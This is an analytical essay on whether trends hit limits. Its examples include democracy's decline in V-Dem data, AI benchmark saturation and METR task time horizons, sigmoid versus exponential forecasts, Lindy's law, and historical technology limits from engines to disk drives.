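Hanson's list of big swings includes the share of nations that are democratic, which he says has risen from a few to more than half. Democracies are no longer a majority, according to V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It classifies a country as a democracy if the country has free and fair multiparty elections and enough freedom of speech and association to make them meaningful.

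There were 36 democracies fifty years earlier and 95 at the peak in 2016, so the decline has undone 14% of the rise. Even that decline is uncertain, because thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are close to the dividing line. Nord and colleagues think the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Counting people gives a very different answer. The share of the world's population living in democracies rose from about 21% in 1975 to 50% in 2005, then fell to 26% in 2025, undoing 83% of the rise.

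Much of the difference comes from India. V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy, mainly because of declines in freedom of expression, the independence of election officials and the fairness of elections. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) notes that the Lexical Index still counts India as a democracy. That index is based on whether a country meets a series of basic conditions, such as competitive elections, and is less sensitive to a gradual loss of freedoms. If V-Dem also classed India as a democracy, 44% of the world's people would live in democracies by its count.

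India also affects the starting point. Its government had declared a state of emergency in 1975 and jailed opponents, and V-Dem did not count it as a democracy that year either. Leaving India out of all three years gives a fairer picture of the rest of the world.

| Measure | 1975 | Peak | 2025 | Share of the rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of democracies | 36 | 95 (2016) | 87 | 14% |
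| People in democracies | 21% | 50% (2005) | 26% | 83% |
| People in democracies, without India | 25% | 39% (2005) | 33% | about 45% |

Measured by population, the decline in democratic rights outside India has undone nearly half of the earlier rise. That is still about three times the share undone when measured by the number of countries. Populous countries have tended to lose more democratic rights than small ones. The 2005 population figures may be slightly below the true peak.

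V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which scores each country from 0 to 1 and includes the rule of law and checks on the government, shows the same pattern. The average across countries is back at its 1995 level, and the average weighted by population is back at its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues also weight countries by the size of their economies, and that average is at its lowest in more than fifty years, with the whole rise since 1975 gone. But this last average can fall without any country becoming less democratic, because China's economy has grown faster than those of Europe and the United States.

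The index also casts doubt on whether democracy belongs on Hanson's list. The average score peaked at 0.41 across countries and 0.39 when weighted by population, less than half of the possible range. By this measure, democracy has never made a big swing and could still rise by more than it ever has.

### Is a full reversal implausible?

Hanson's argument works only if it is implausible that variables return to the other end of their range. None of these three series has done so. Airliners are still about 90 times as fast as horses, literacy is at or near its highest level, and many more people live in democracies than in the nineteenth century, when there were hardly any.

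The share of people living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% twenty years later. That reversed about half of the rise from a starting point close to zero, and more than four fifths of the rise since 1975. The 24-point fall was almost as large as the 29-point gain of the previous thirty years. A forecaster in 2005 who had ruled out a full reversal might easily have expected only small losses, but a variable can change nearly as much as before without passing a limit or going all the way back.

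Democracy has declined before. According to Our World in Data, more than half of the world's democracies broke down in the 1930s, and democracy declined again in the 1960s and 1970s. People later reversed both declines, and democracy reached new highs. These recoveries give some reason to expect another, but two cases are few, and neither shows how long it would take.

The plausibility of a reversal also depends on what sustains the variable. People who learn to read usually keep the skill for life. About 130 million people turn 15 each year, out of roughly 6 billion adults, so even if none of them could read, world literacy would fall by only about two percentage points a year. Returning to the level of 1820 would take at least fifty years. Democracy has no such protection, because a coup can end it in a day and an elected government can dismantle it within a decade. Hanson lists both, but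 his premise is much safer for literacy than for democracy.

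## Artificial intelligence: test scores and the length of tasks

Literacy in the United States took about a century to saturate, but tests of artificial intelligence (AI) can saturate in little more than a year. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

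These scores come from different sets of problems. The 5% is for the original 50. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so errors in the test may have caused some of the failures of 2025, but they can hardly explain most of the change. Even if 21 of the original 50 problems had errors, and the best model of 2025 had solved all 21 without getting credit, it would still have solved fewer than half of the set.

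By definition, no score can exceed 100%, but this limit applies only to these 43 problems, and mathematicians can write harder ones. The test also stops distinguishing between models near the limit. A model that fails one in a hundred problems of this kind would solve all 43 correctly 65% of the time, and a model that fails one in a thousand would do so 96% of the time, so more often than not both would score 100%.

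### How a score can flatten while ability keeps rising

Percentage scores are also a poor guide to the shape of progress. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four tests on which the business professor Ethan Mollick had described AI progress as exponential. One of them, GDPval, compares AI models' work with that of human experts. Mollick's curve for it stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April. Splained rightly rejects an exponential curve for such a score, but the further conclusion that AI itself is improving along a logistic curve does not follow.

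Statisticians who study exams often assume that the log-odds of a person solving a problem equal the person's ability minus the problem's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year without end, the score on problems of any fixed difficulty follows a logistic curve toward 100%. The score flattens because the test is running out of problems that the person fails.

When models approach the maximum score on a test, researchers write a harder one. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, introduced a test of professional and scientific work on which the best model scores 12%. Epoch combines many tests into a single index with no fixed maximum. The index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских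 задач* (2026).

An index like this can show that progress continues, but its points have no natural size. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which every unit represents the same improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, he thinks, people cannot settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

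### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR tries to measure AI ability in a more natural unit, the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model works, and models typically finish several times faster than people do.

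METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits the curve

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β × log₂( h / t )

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%.

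Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever a task is twice as long. The formula then simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*).

| Time horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 98% | 80% |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next. Someone who tested models only on one-hour tasks would see progress slow after the third row, even though success on 16-hour tasks was rising fastest then. The logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. The same progress can therefore look exponential, linear or S-shaped, depending on which measure the chart shows.

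Equal multiples of the horizon can also represent unequal gains. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

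METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table shows some of the horizons measured for leading models. Those up to GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

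| Model | When METR published a reading | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so its measurements from that year are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

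### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon has no upper bound, but METR can only measure one if it has tasks too long for the model to complete reliably. The longest tasks in the enlarged set take people about 30 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged when it released the set that relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the newest models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound. If the next models had all received the same measurement, a shortage of long tasks would have been as likely an explanation as a halt in the models' progress.

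METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of work in general. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who knew it well would often be faster. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations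 useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly found its clearest evidence of faster progress in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models.

Figures from real work are much lower than METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months, but half of the shorter tasks still defeated models newer than the one with a horizon of at least 16 hours. (OpenAI notes that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.)

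In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest. This gap matters for forecasting AI's effects, but it is between clean tasks and messy ones, and neither set of figures is evidence of a ceiling.

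### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing.

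The sigmoid fit the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimizes errors in its logarithm. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while a 50% error on a four-minute horizon is only 2 minutes. The newest models, which have the longest horizons, therefore largely determined the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

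They also proposed a more detailed model, in which two components multiply together:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and general training. "Reasoning" is the skill of working through a problem step by step before answering, which developers began to train into models on a large scale in 2024. The reasoning component is zero for models without that training. Each component follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

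A product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. While all the components are early in their growth, their percentage growth rates add up. When one levels off, it stops contributing, and the product stops growing only after the last one does. Ge and colleagues prove this for components with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth should then slow each time a component levels off, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can allow for this because it adds reasoning as a new component partway through. Another new component could likewise keep the growth going, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether one will appear.

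They state that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile existing forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The ICML conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps this statement and calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts, though its title is much more definite than the first version's.

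### The curve against later readings

The fitted sigmoid has its inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR's readings on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so if it passed between these readings, the ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the implied ceiling. METR published its measurement of 4 hours 50 minutes on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the latest of the 15 models in the fit is from November. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, in the same month as the preprint.

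METR's original exponential also predicted poorly. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Grok 4's reading in July 2025, it would have been 3 hours 40 minutes in February 2026, less than a third of the actual reading. Ge and colleagues' two-component model gives values similar to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so it was probably too low by a similar amount in February. After that date, it departs from the exponential and approaches a plateau. The growth that METR reported in November is evidence against that plateau, but it covers only the first few months in which the two curves differ.

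These readings refute the fitted ceiling of three to four hours, but they do not show whether the horizon has a ceiling at all, because a sigmoid with a higher ceiling could pass through the same points. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so if growth at a horizon of 16 hours were still at least 90% of its early rate, the ceiling would be at least 160 hours. It could also be 16,000 hours, and early data cannot distinguish between the two, as Pearl and Reed's population forecast showed. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve.

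### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten mocks official forecasts of birth rates and solar power, but gives first place to a paper on METR's graph, which he attributes to "a team from Wharton" in early 2026. He almost certainly means Ge and Hamsa Bastani's preprint, which dates from February 2026 and fits a sigmoid to METR's data. Ge works at the Wharton School, and Bastani is in one of its departments. Alexander treats the curve as their prediction of the likely future. This is unfair because they said they were not making a forecast, although the paper's conference title suggests one.

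His more general argument does not depend on that paper. He agrees that no process can grow forever, but points out that we can't tell from this when growth will stop. He thinks anyone who claims that AI will level off below some dangerous level should either model what drives its progress or explain why they reject the default forecast for a process that nobody understands. His default is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, another eruption within the hour is quite likely if a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but not if it says 100,000 years ago.

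To derive the rule, suppose that a trend will last *D* years in total, and that we come across it at a random moment after *T* years. The share of its life that has passed, *T*/*D*, is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another *t* years if *D* is at least *T* + *t*, which means that *T*/*D* is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of this is

P(at least *t* more years) = T / (T + t)

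Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *T* is 7. The chance that the era lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gives. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 50%.

Seven years is therefore the median. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but the average under this rule is infinite, because the chance of a very long continuation shrinks too slowly. If no trend could last more than another 100 years, the average would be about 19 years, and with a cutoff at 1,000 years it would be about 35. The rule's predictions are also very imprecise, with a 5% chance that the trend ends within four and a half months and a 5% chance that it lasts more than another 133 years.

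### Objections to the duration rule

Some of the historical trends already discussed give an idea of how the rule performs.

| Trend and date of forecast | Years it had lasted | Median end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population growth, 1920 | 130 | 2050 | Still growing in 2020 |
| US oil production, 1956 | 76 | 2032 | Peaked in 1970 |
| Record female life expectancy, 2002 | 162 | 2164 | About two years below the trend by 2025 |
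| Processor clock speed, 2003 | 18 | 2021 | Growth nearly stopped around 2004 |

These cases aren't a fair test of the rule's accuracy, since three of the trends are of interest here because they faltered. A fair test would apply the rule to many trends at regular intervals. The cases do show that the rule can't warn of a turning point. The longer a trend has lasted, the longer the rule predicts it will continue, so it predicts the longest continuation just before the trend ends. In 1956 the rule would have given oil production only a 16% chance of peaking by 1970. Hubbert's forecast, which used an estimate of the recoverable oil, was much better.

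The answer also depends on when the trend began, and the rule gives no basis for choosing a starting date. Alexander notes that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Counting from then would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, it had lasted about two years by late 2026, and the chance would be about 50%.

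The rule also does not distinguish levelling off from speeding up. Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes a change to faster growth. METR's horizon has already sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. His 22% therefore covers a change in either direction within two years, not just a slowdown in AI progress.

The derivation assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment, but people tend to ask whether a trend is ending when they have some reason to wonder. Alexander reserves the rule for "conditions of true ignorance" and questions whether its probability distribution means anything for AI. The rule is a reasonable answer to someone who knows only that exponential growth must end, but it should carry little weight once there is evidence about what drives the growth.

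There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up, but people disagree about what it means. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

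Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who offer a different explanation. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If they are right, part of the recent pace has an economic limit, since spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

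## Which limits held and which failed

AI time horizons had exceeded the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' curve before they released it, while Carnot's limit on engine efficiency has held for two centuries. The table lists both limits with the others discussed so far.

| Variable | Stated limit | Kind | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 197 million (1920) | Assumed | Logistic curve fitted to census counts | Continued movement; passed in the 1960s |
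| Total recoverable US oil | 200 billion barrels (1956) | Design | Geologists' estimates for the techniques of the day | Continued movement; passed by 2021 |
| Life expectancy | 64.75 years (1928) | Design | Lowest death rates Dublin thought possible | Continued movement; already passed |
| Life expectancy | 85 years (1990) | Design | Medicine that cannot slow ageing | Passed in Hong Kong only |
| Optical printing | 1.44 micrometres (late 1970s) | Design | Optical formula with the experts' own numbers | Continued movement, to 0.037 |
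| Transistor leakage | Does not shrink with the transistor (1974) | Physical | Behaviour of electrons at room temperature | Held; shift from clock speed to more cores |
| Engine efficiency | 1 − T_cold/T_hot (1824) | Physical | Heat never moves from cold to hot by itself | Held; best plants at about 76% of it |
| Silicon solar cells | 29.4% | Physical | How silicon absorbs light and loses energy | Held; shift to stacked cells |
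| Price of solar systems | 22 floors (1997–2020) | Assumed | Mostly expert judgement | Average price below 10 of them by 2020 |
| Yearly solar installations | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 (2018) | Assumed | Existing and announced policies | Continued movement, to about 600 GW |
| Fertility | About 2.1 children (2000) | Assumed | Replacement level | South Korea fell to 0.72, then rose slightly |
| Passenger speed | Acceleration is over (1965) | Assumed | Platt's view that more speed would matter little | Held, apart from Concorde |
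| Adult literacy | 100% | Definitional | A share of adults | Held; saturation in rich countries |
| People living in democracies | 100% | Definitional | A share of people | Held; reversal from 50% to 26% |
| AI time horizon | Under 4 hours (2026) | Assumed | Logistic curve fitted to 15 models | Continued movement; already passed |

(The solar installation scenario and the AI curve came from people who said that they were not making predictions.)

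### Four explanations

All five limits derived from a definition or from physics have held, while five of the six assumed limits failed. Platt's judgement about passenger speed fits this pattern worst, because he didn't derive it, yet it has been right for sixty years apart from Concorde.

Part of this pattern arises because people relabel limits after the fact. When engineers pass a supposed physical limit, people conclude that it was never physical. The experts who calculated a limit of 1.44 micrometres from an equation in optics would probably have called it physical. It looks like a design limit now because engineers later changed every number the experts had put into the equation. To tell the two kinds of limit apart in advance, a forecaster has to ask whether the inputs could change as well as whether the equation is correct.

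Five cases are also very few. Even in a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, since at that rate all five limits would still hold about one time in twenty. Carnot's limit deserves trust because of the argument behind it.

Whether a limit applies to one design or to every design probably explains better which limits held. Dublin, Hubbert and the lithography experts all described what people could do with the methods of their day, and others later passed their figures using new methods. Carnot's argument covers anything that turns heat into work. Transistor leakage fits this explanation worst, because a limit on one design can still last if nobody develops a better one. The leakage limit applies only to ordinary silicon transistors at room temperature, yet more than twenty years after clock speeds stalled, chipmakers still have no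 replacement on the market that escapes it.

It may also matter whether people want the variable itself or use it as a stand-in for something else. Few people lose interest in living longer, but computer designers could give up on clock speed and add processors. Limits on stand-ins should therefore hold more often, because people can stop trying to improve them. Optical printing is the clearest exception. Chip buyers care about price and speed, not line width, and the industry had two rival technologies in development, yet engineers still went far past the stated limit. The distinction is more useful for judging how much it matters that a limit held. Buyers of solar panels, for example, want cheap electricity, not efficiency for its own sake.

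Continued demand explains why chipmakers kept shrinking their circuits while airlines stopped buying faster planes. Engines fit this explanation worst. Fuel costs money, so people have wanted more efficient engines since Newcomen built his three centuries ago, but that demand has not moved Carnot's limit. Demand affects whether anyone tests a limit on present methods, but it can't change a limit that applies to every method. It also has little to do with a national fertility rate, which no couple chooses.

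A limit on present methods tends to fail if people still want more and can develop another method. The second condition is harder to judge in advance. In 1956, for example, nobody could have said with confidence whether drillers would learn to produce oil from shale.

### Disk drives: one technology, several limits

Another way to test a limit is to compare firms that use the same technology. If physics sets the limit, they should all stop improving at about the same level of performance.

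Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) studies the disk drive industry. A disk drive stores data as tiny magnetized spots on a spinning disk, which a part called the head writes and reads. Finer heads allow more data per square inch. Manufacturers first made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and later switched to thin-film heads, built up in layers much like computer chips.

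The firms disagreed about when ferrite heads would reach their performance limit. IBM switched to thin-film heads early, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite heads and reached far higher recording densities with them than the early switchers had. Christensen found that progress in a component did flatten, but at different levels in different firms. He also found that firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that stayed with the older components.

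The early switchers therefore can't have stopped at a physical limit. They may have reached the limit of their own skills, or switched because they expected a limit. Ferrite presumably had a limit, and thin-film heads eventually replaced it everywhere, so the engineers who foresaw its end were right that it would be replaced but wrong about the level of performance it could reach. According to Henderson, Christensen thought the technology was "too complex" to forecast accurately.

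This is still only one industry, and its engineers could try many small improvements quickly. A firm that builds power stations has fewer chances to learn that a competitor's limit was wrong.

### Steps instead of a single S-curve

In a 2004 working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, Sood and Tellis used performance data for 23 technologies to question whether a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. Managers often read a flattening curve as a sign that a technology is near its limit, which assumes that it does. Sood and Tellis's 2005 article, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, covered 14 technologies from four markets.

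Sood and Tellis examined the recorded performance of each technology over time and found that it typically stayed the same for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once, and sometimes never crossed. This contradicts the standard account, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up better.

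If progress comes in jumps, several flat years are poor evidence of a ceiling. Suppose a technology has no ceiling and improves in steps that arrive at random, once every eight years on average. The chance of no step in the next five years is exp(−5/8), or 54%, and the chance of none in ten years is 29%. A manager who abandoned every technology after five flat years would give up on many that were about to improve.

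The finding has weaknesses. Some of the steps may come from the timing of product releases, because the best product on sale can stay the same for years while laboratory performance improves steadily. A single measure of performance can also miss progress in price or reliability. The finding describes the shape of the path, and a technology that improves in steps can still reach a limit, so these results do not show that the technologies lacked limits.

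Sood and Tellis wrote the largest follow-up with two colleagues, so it is not independent. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets, with an average of 32 years of data for each. Their model, Step And Wait, predicts the size of each jump and the length of the wait before it. They compared it with eight other models, including logistic and exponential curves, and report that it predicted better than the traditional methods. Moore's law did not hold across markets, or even for every technology in a single market.

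*Limit to improvement* (2010) followed the purposes that technologies serve instead of individual technologies. It examined historical data on energy, transport, and information and communication, and concluded that improvement had generally continued without limit because new technologies kept arriving. Many were substantially better than their predecessors from their first serious use, which again conflicts with the standard account. But this comparison favours newcomers, since an invention that was worse than its predecessor might never have reached serious use. The general conclusion also depends on how progress is measured. Transport has kept improving in fuel use per passenger, for instance, but airliners have not kept getting faster.

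Even where S-curves describe the past well, they may not help with forecasting. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of scientific papers in different technical fields using S-curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values and errors and assumes no ceiling. The two methods were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the average percentage error of the S-curves was about a hundred times as large as ARIMA's. Fitting a ceiling therefore added little accuracy in most fields and made forecasts much worse in some of the fields where they would have been most useful. However, the number of papers measures technical progress only indirectly, since a field can lose researchers while its products keep improving.

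### Why broken limits are easier to find

None of these studies takes a list of published limits and counts how many failed. The table at the start of this section can't be used for such a count, because its cases were chosen as illustrations.

Collections of broken limits have a similar problem. A broken limit makes a good story, with a confident expert and an inventor who proved the expert wrong. Cosmos' *Human ingenuity demolishes historical barriers but not all* is one such essay. It concludes that ingenuity overcomes technological limits, except for laws of physics such as the speed of light. Its writer marvels that each square metre of an Airbus A380's wing can lift 663 kilograms, compared with 7 for the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903. The writer also never foresaw that good cameras would fit into phones, but a surprise remembered afterwards doesn't show what limit the writer would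 have stated beforehand.

Limits that hold attract much less attention than limits that fail. Henderson mentions the historian Edward Constant's account of how aircraft engineers predicted the limits of the piston engine from basic physics. The engineers turned to jets, and few people now describe this as a successful forecast of a limit. Nobody counts the failed perpetual-motion machines either, though each one is consistent with the limits set by the laws of thermodynamics.

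A collection of known limits can greatly overstate the failure rate if broken limits are more likely to be noticed than limits that held. Suppose experts publish 100 limits and 20 fail. A writer who hears about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the limits that held will collect 10 broken limits and 4 unbroken ones. The failure rate in that collection is 71%, but the true rate is 20%. If the writer were equally likely to hear of both kinds, a 71% failure rate in the collection would be about right. We therefore can't work out the true rate from the collection without knowing how much likelier a broken limit is to be noticed.

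Oeppen and Vaupel's history of limits to life expectancy covers only limits that were surpassed, so it can't show how often limits fail. Way and colleagues' list of floors on the cost of solar systems is better, because it includes floors that prices had not reached, and it gives a failure rate of 45%. But the newest floors were less than a year old, so prices had had little time to fall below them. The ten failures are also not independent evidence, because one long fall in the price of solar systems caused them all.

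### A sample that could give a failure rate

A useful sample would start from limits recorded before anyone knew whether they would hold. It might include every limit stated in a particular set of journals or industry roadmaps in a given year, whether or not anyone remembers it. Each entry would need a date, a value and a rule for deciding whether the limit had failed.

A count of which limits held has to leave out vague statements or make them precise at the start. Sood and colleagues point out that people quote Moore's law as a doubling either every year or every 18 months. Over ten years, the first version predicts more than a 1,000-fold improvement and the second only about 100-fold, so a defender can choose whichever fits. Limits can be vague in the same way, so someone who says that life expectancy cannot exceed 85 should state whether the limit applies to a single city, and whether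 it applies to women separately from men.

Athletics and swimming offer nearly the right kind of data. In *Limit to improvement in running and swimming* (2011), Chang and Baek used about a hundred years of world records to estimate a maximum for each of 61 events and the time needed to reach it. The average time was between 7.5 and 10.5 years. That period has now passed, so anyone could compare the estimates with today's records. The comparison would still need a rule about equipment, because swimmers in polyurethane suits broke dozens of world records in 2009, and the sport's governing body then banned the suits.

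Some limits in any sample will not yet have failed when the data are collected, and a limit from last year has had little time to fail. The usual solution is to count the years each limit was followed, stopping when it fails or the data end. Suppose 10 of 40 limits fail over a combined 500 years. The failure rate is 2% a year. If that rate is constant, a similar limit has about an 18% chance of failing within ten years.

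The collector should also record how far the variable was from its limit. Practical computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, so another year without a violation is very weak evidence that the limit holds. The efficiency limit for silicon solar cells is being tested much harder, because several companies are trying to raise a record that is already close to it.

### Limits that people make true

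Belief in a limit can slow a technology's progress. If a company decides that a technology is nearly exhausted, it moves money and engineers to a rival technology. The old one then improves more slowly, which seems to confirm the decision. Christensen thought this had happened in some disk drive firms, where the forecast may have caused the lack of progress rather than resulted from it. Sood and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Golder and Tellis that technologies can mature because firms abandon them one after another.

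Sood and colleagues' results are consistent with this. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, performance improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. The researchers had considered two opposite possibilities, that rival technologies would spur each other on or that they would have to share a limited supply of money and researchers. The data fit the second better, although this correlation can't show that money was the reason.

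Henderson argues that belief in a natural limit shaped both investment and users' behaviour in lithography. IBM spent its billion dollars on X-rays, and trade magazines were still running headlines such as "X-Ray Lithography, Wave of the Future?" in 1989. Yet lens makers and chipmakers kept improving optical printing, so it did not stall. A forecast is much less likely to be self-fulfilling when some firms don't believe it and can profit from proving it wrong.

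The expectation that an old technology will be replaced can even speed up its improvement, because it gives the technology's makers a reason to work harder. Henderson cites work by Utterback and Kim on home iceboxes, which improved dramatically once electric refrigerators arrived, and on steam locomotives, which underwent major innovations after diesel was introduced. Gas lighting improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

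Forecasts of growth can fulfil themselves too. According to Sood and colleagues, Moore himself suggested in 2003 that his law had driven chip companies to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. Moore's law therefore held partly because companies believed it and acted on it.

Plotting progress against research effort, as well as against time, helps separate a real limit from one that people made true by cutting research. Suppose that every 1,000 person-years of research improves a technology by 10%. If companies cut their research from 1,000 person-years a year to 200, annual progress falls from 10% to about 2%. A chart against time then shows a plateau, while a chart against total research shows no slowdown. Henderson drew both charts for optical printing, and both seemed to show the technology nearing exhaustion because each improvement took more effort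 than the last, but the end didn't come when forecast. Rising effort per improvement is therefore a warning of a limit at best, while steady effort per improvement is stronger evidence that a plateau comes from lost funding.

A sample of recorded limits would also need these figures for research spending. Without them, a limit would count as having held even if everyone had abandoned the technology on an expert's advice.

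## What limits on single variables imply for the total amount of change

Knowing exactly which limits will hold is not enough to predict whether change as a whole is about to slow, because other variables might start to change. The economist Robert Gordon, who remarked that travel could speed up from the horse to the jet only once, thinks this slowdown has already happened, at least in the United States.

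### Changes that could happen only once

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor toilets. The third began with computers around 1960. Gordon considers the second the most important because it changed nearly every part of daily life. For example, the average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, a chore that indoor plumbing permanently eliminated.

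Several of these changes covered most of their possible range. The urban share of the American population rose from 24.9% in 1870 to 73.7% in 1970, according to Gordon's *The end of economic growth* (2016), so it could rise by only another 26 points after that. Indoor temperatures swung between freezing and stifling until central heating and air conditioning held them at about 72 °F all year. That limit comes from people's preferences rather than from physics, since engineers could easily make rooms hotter.

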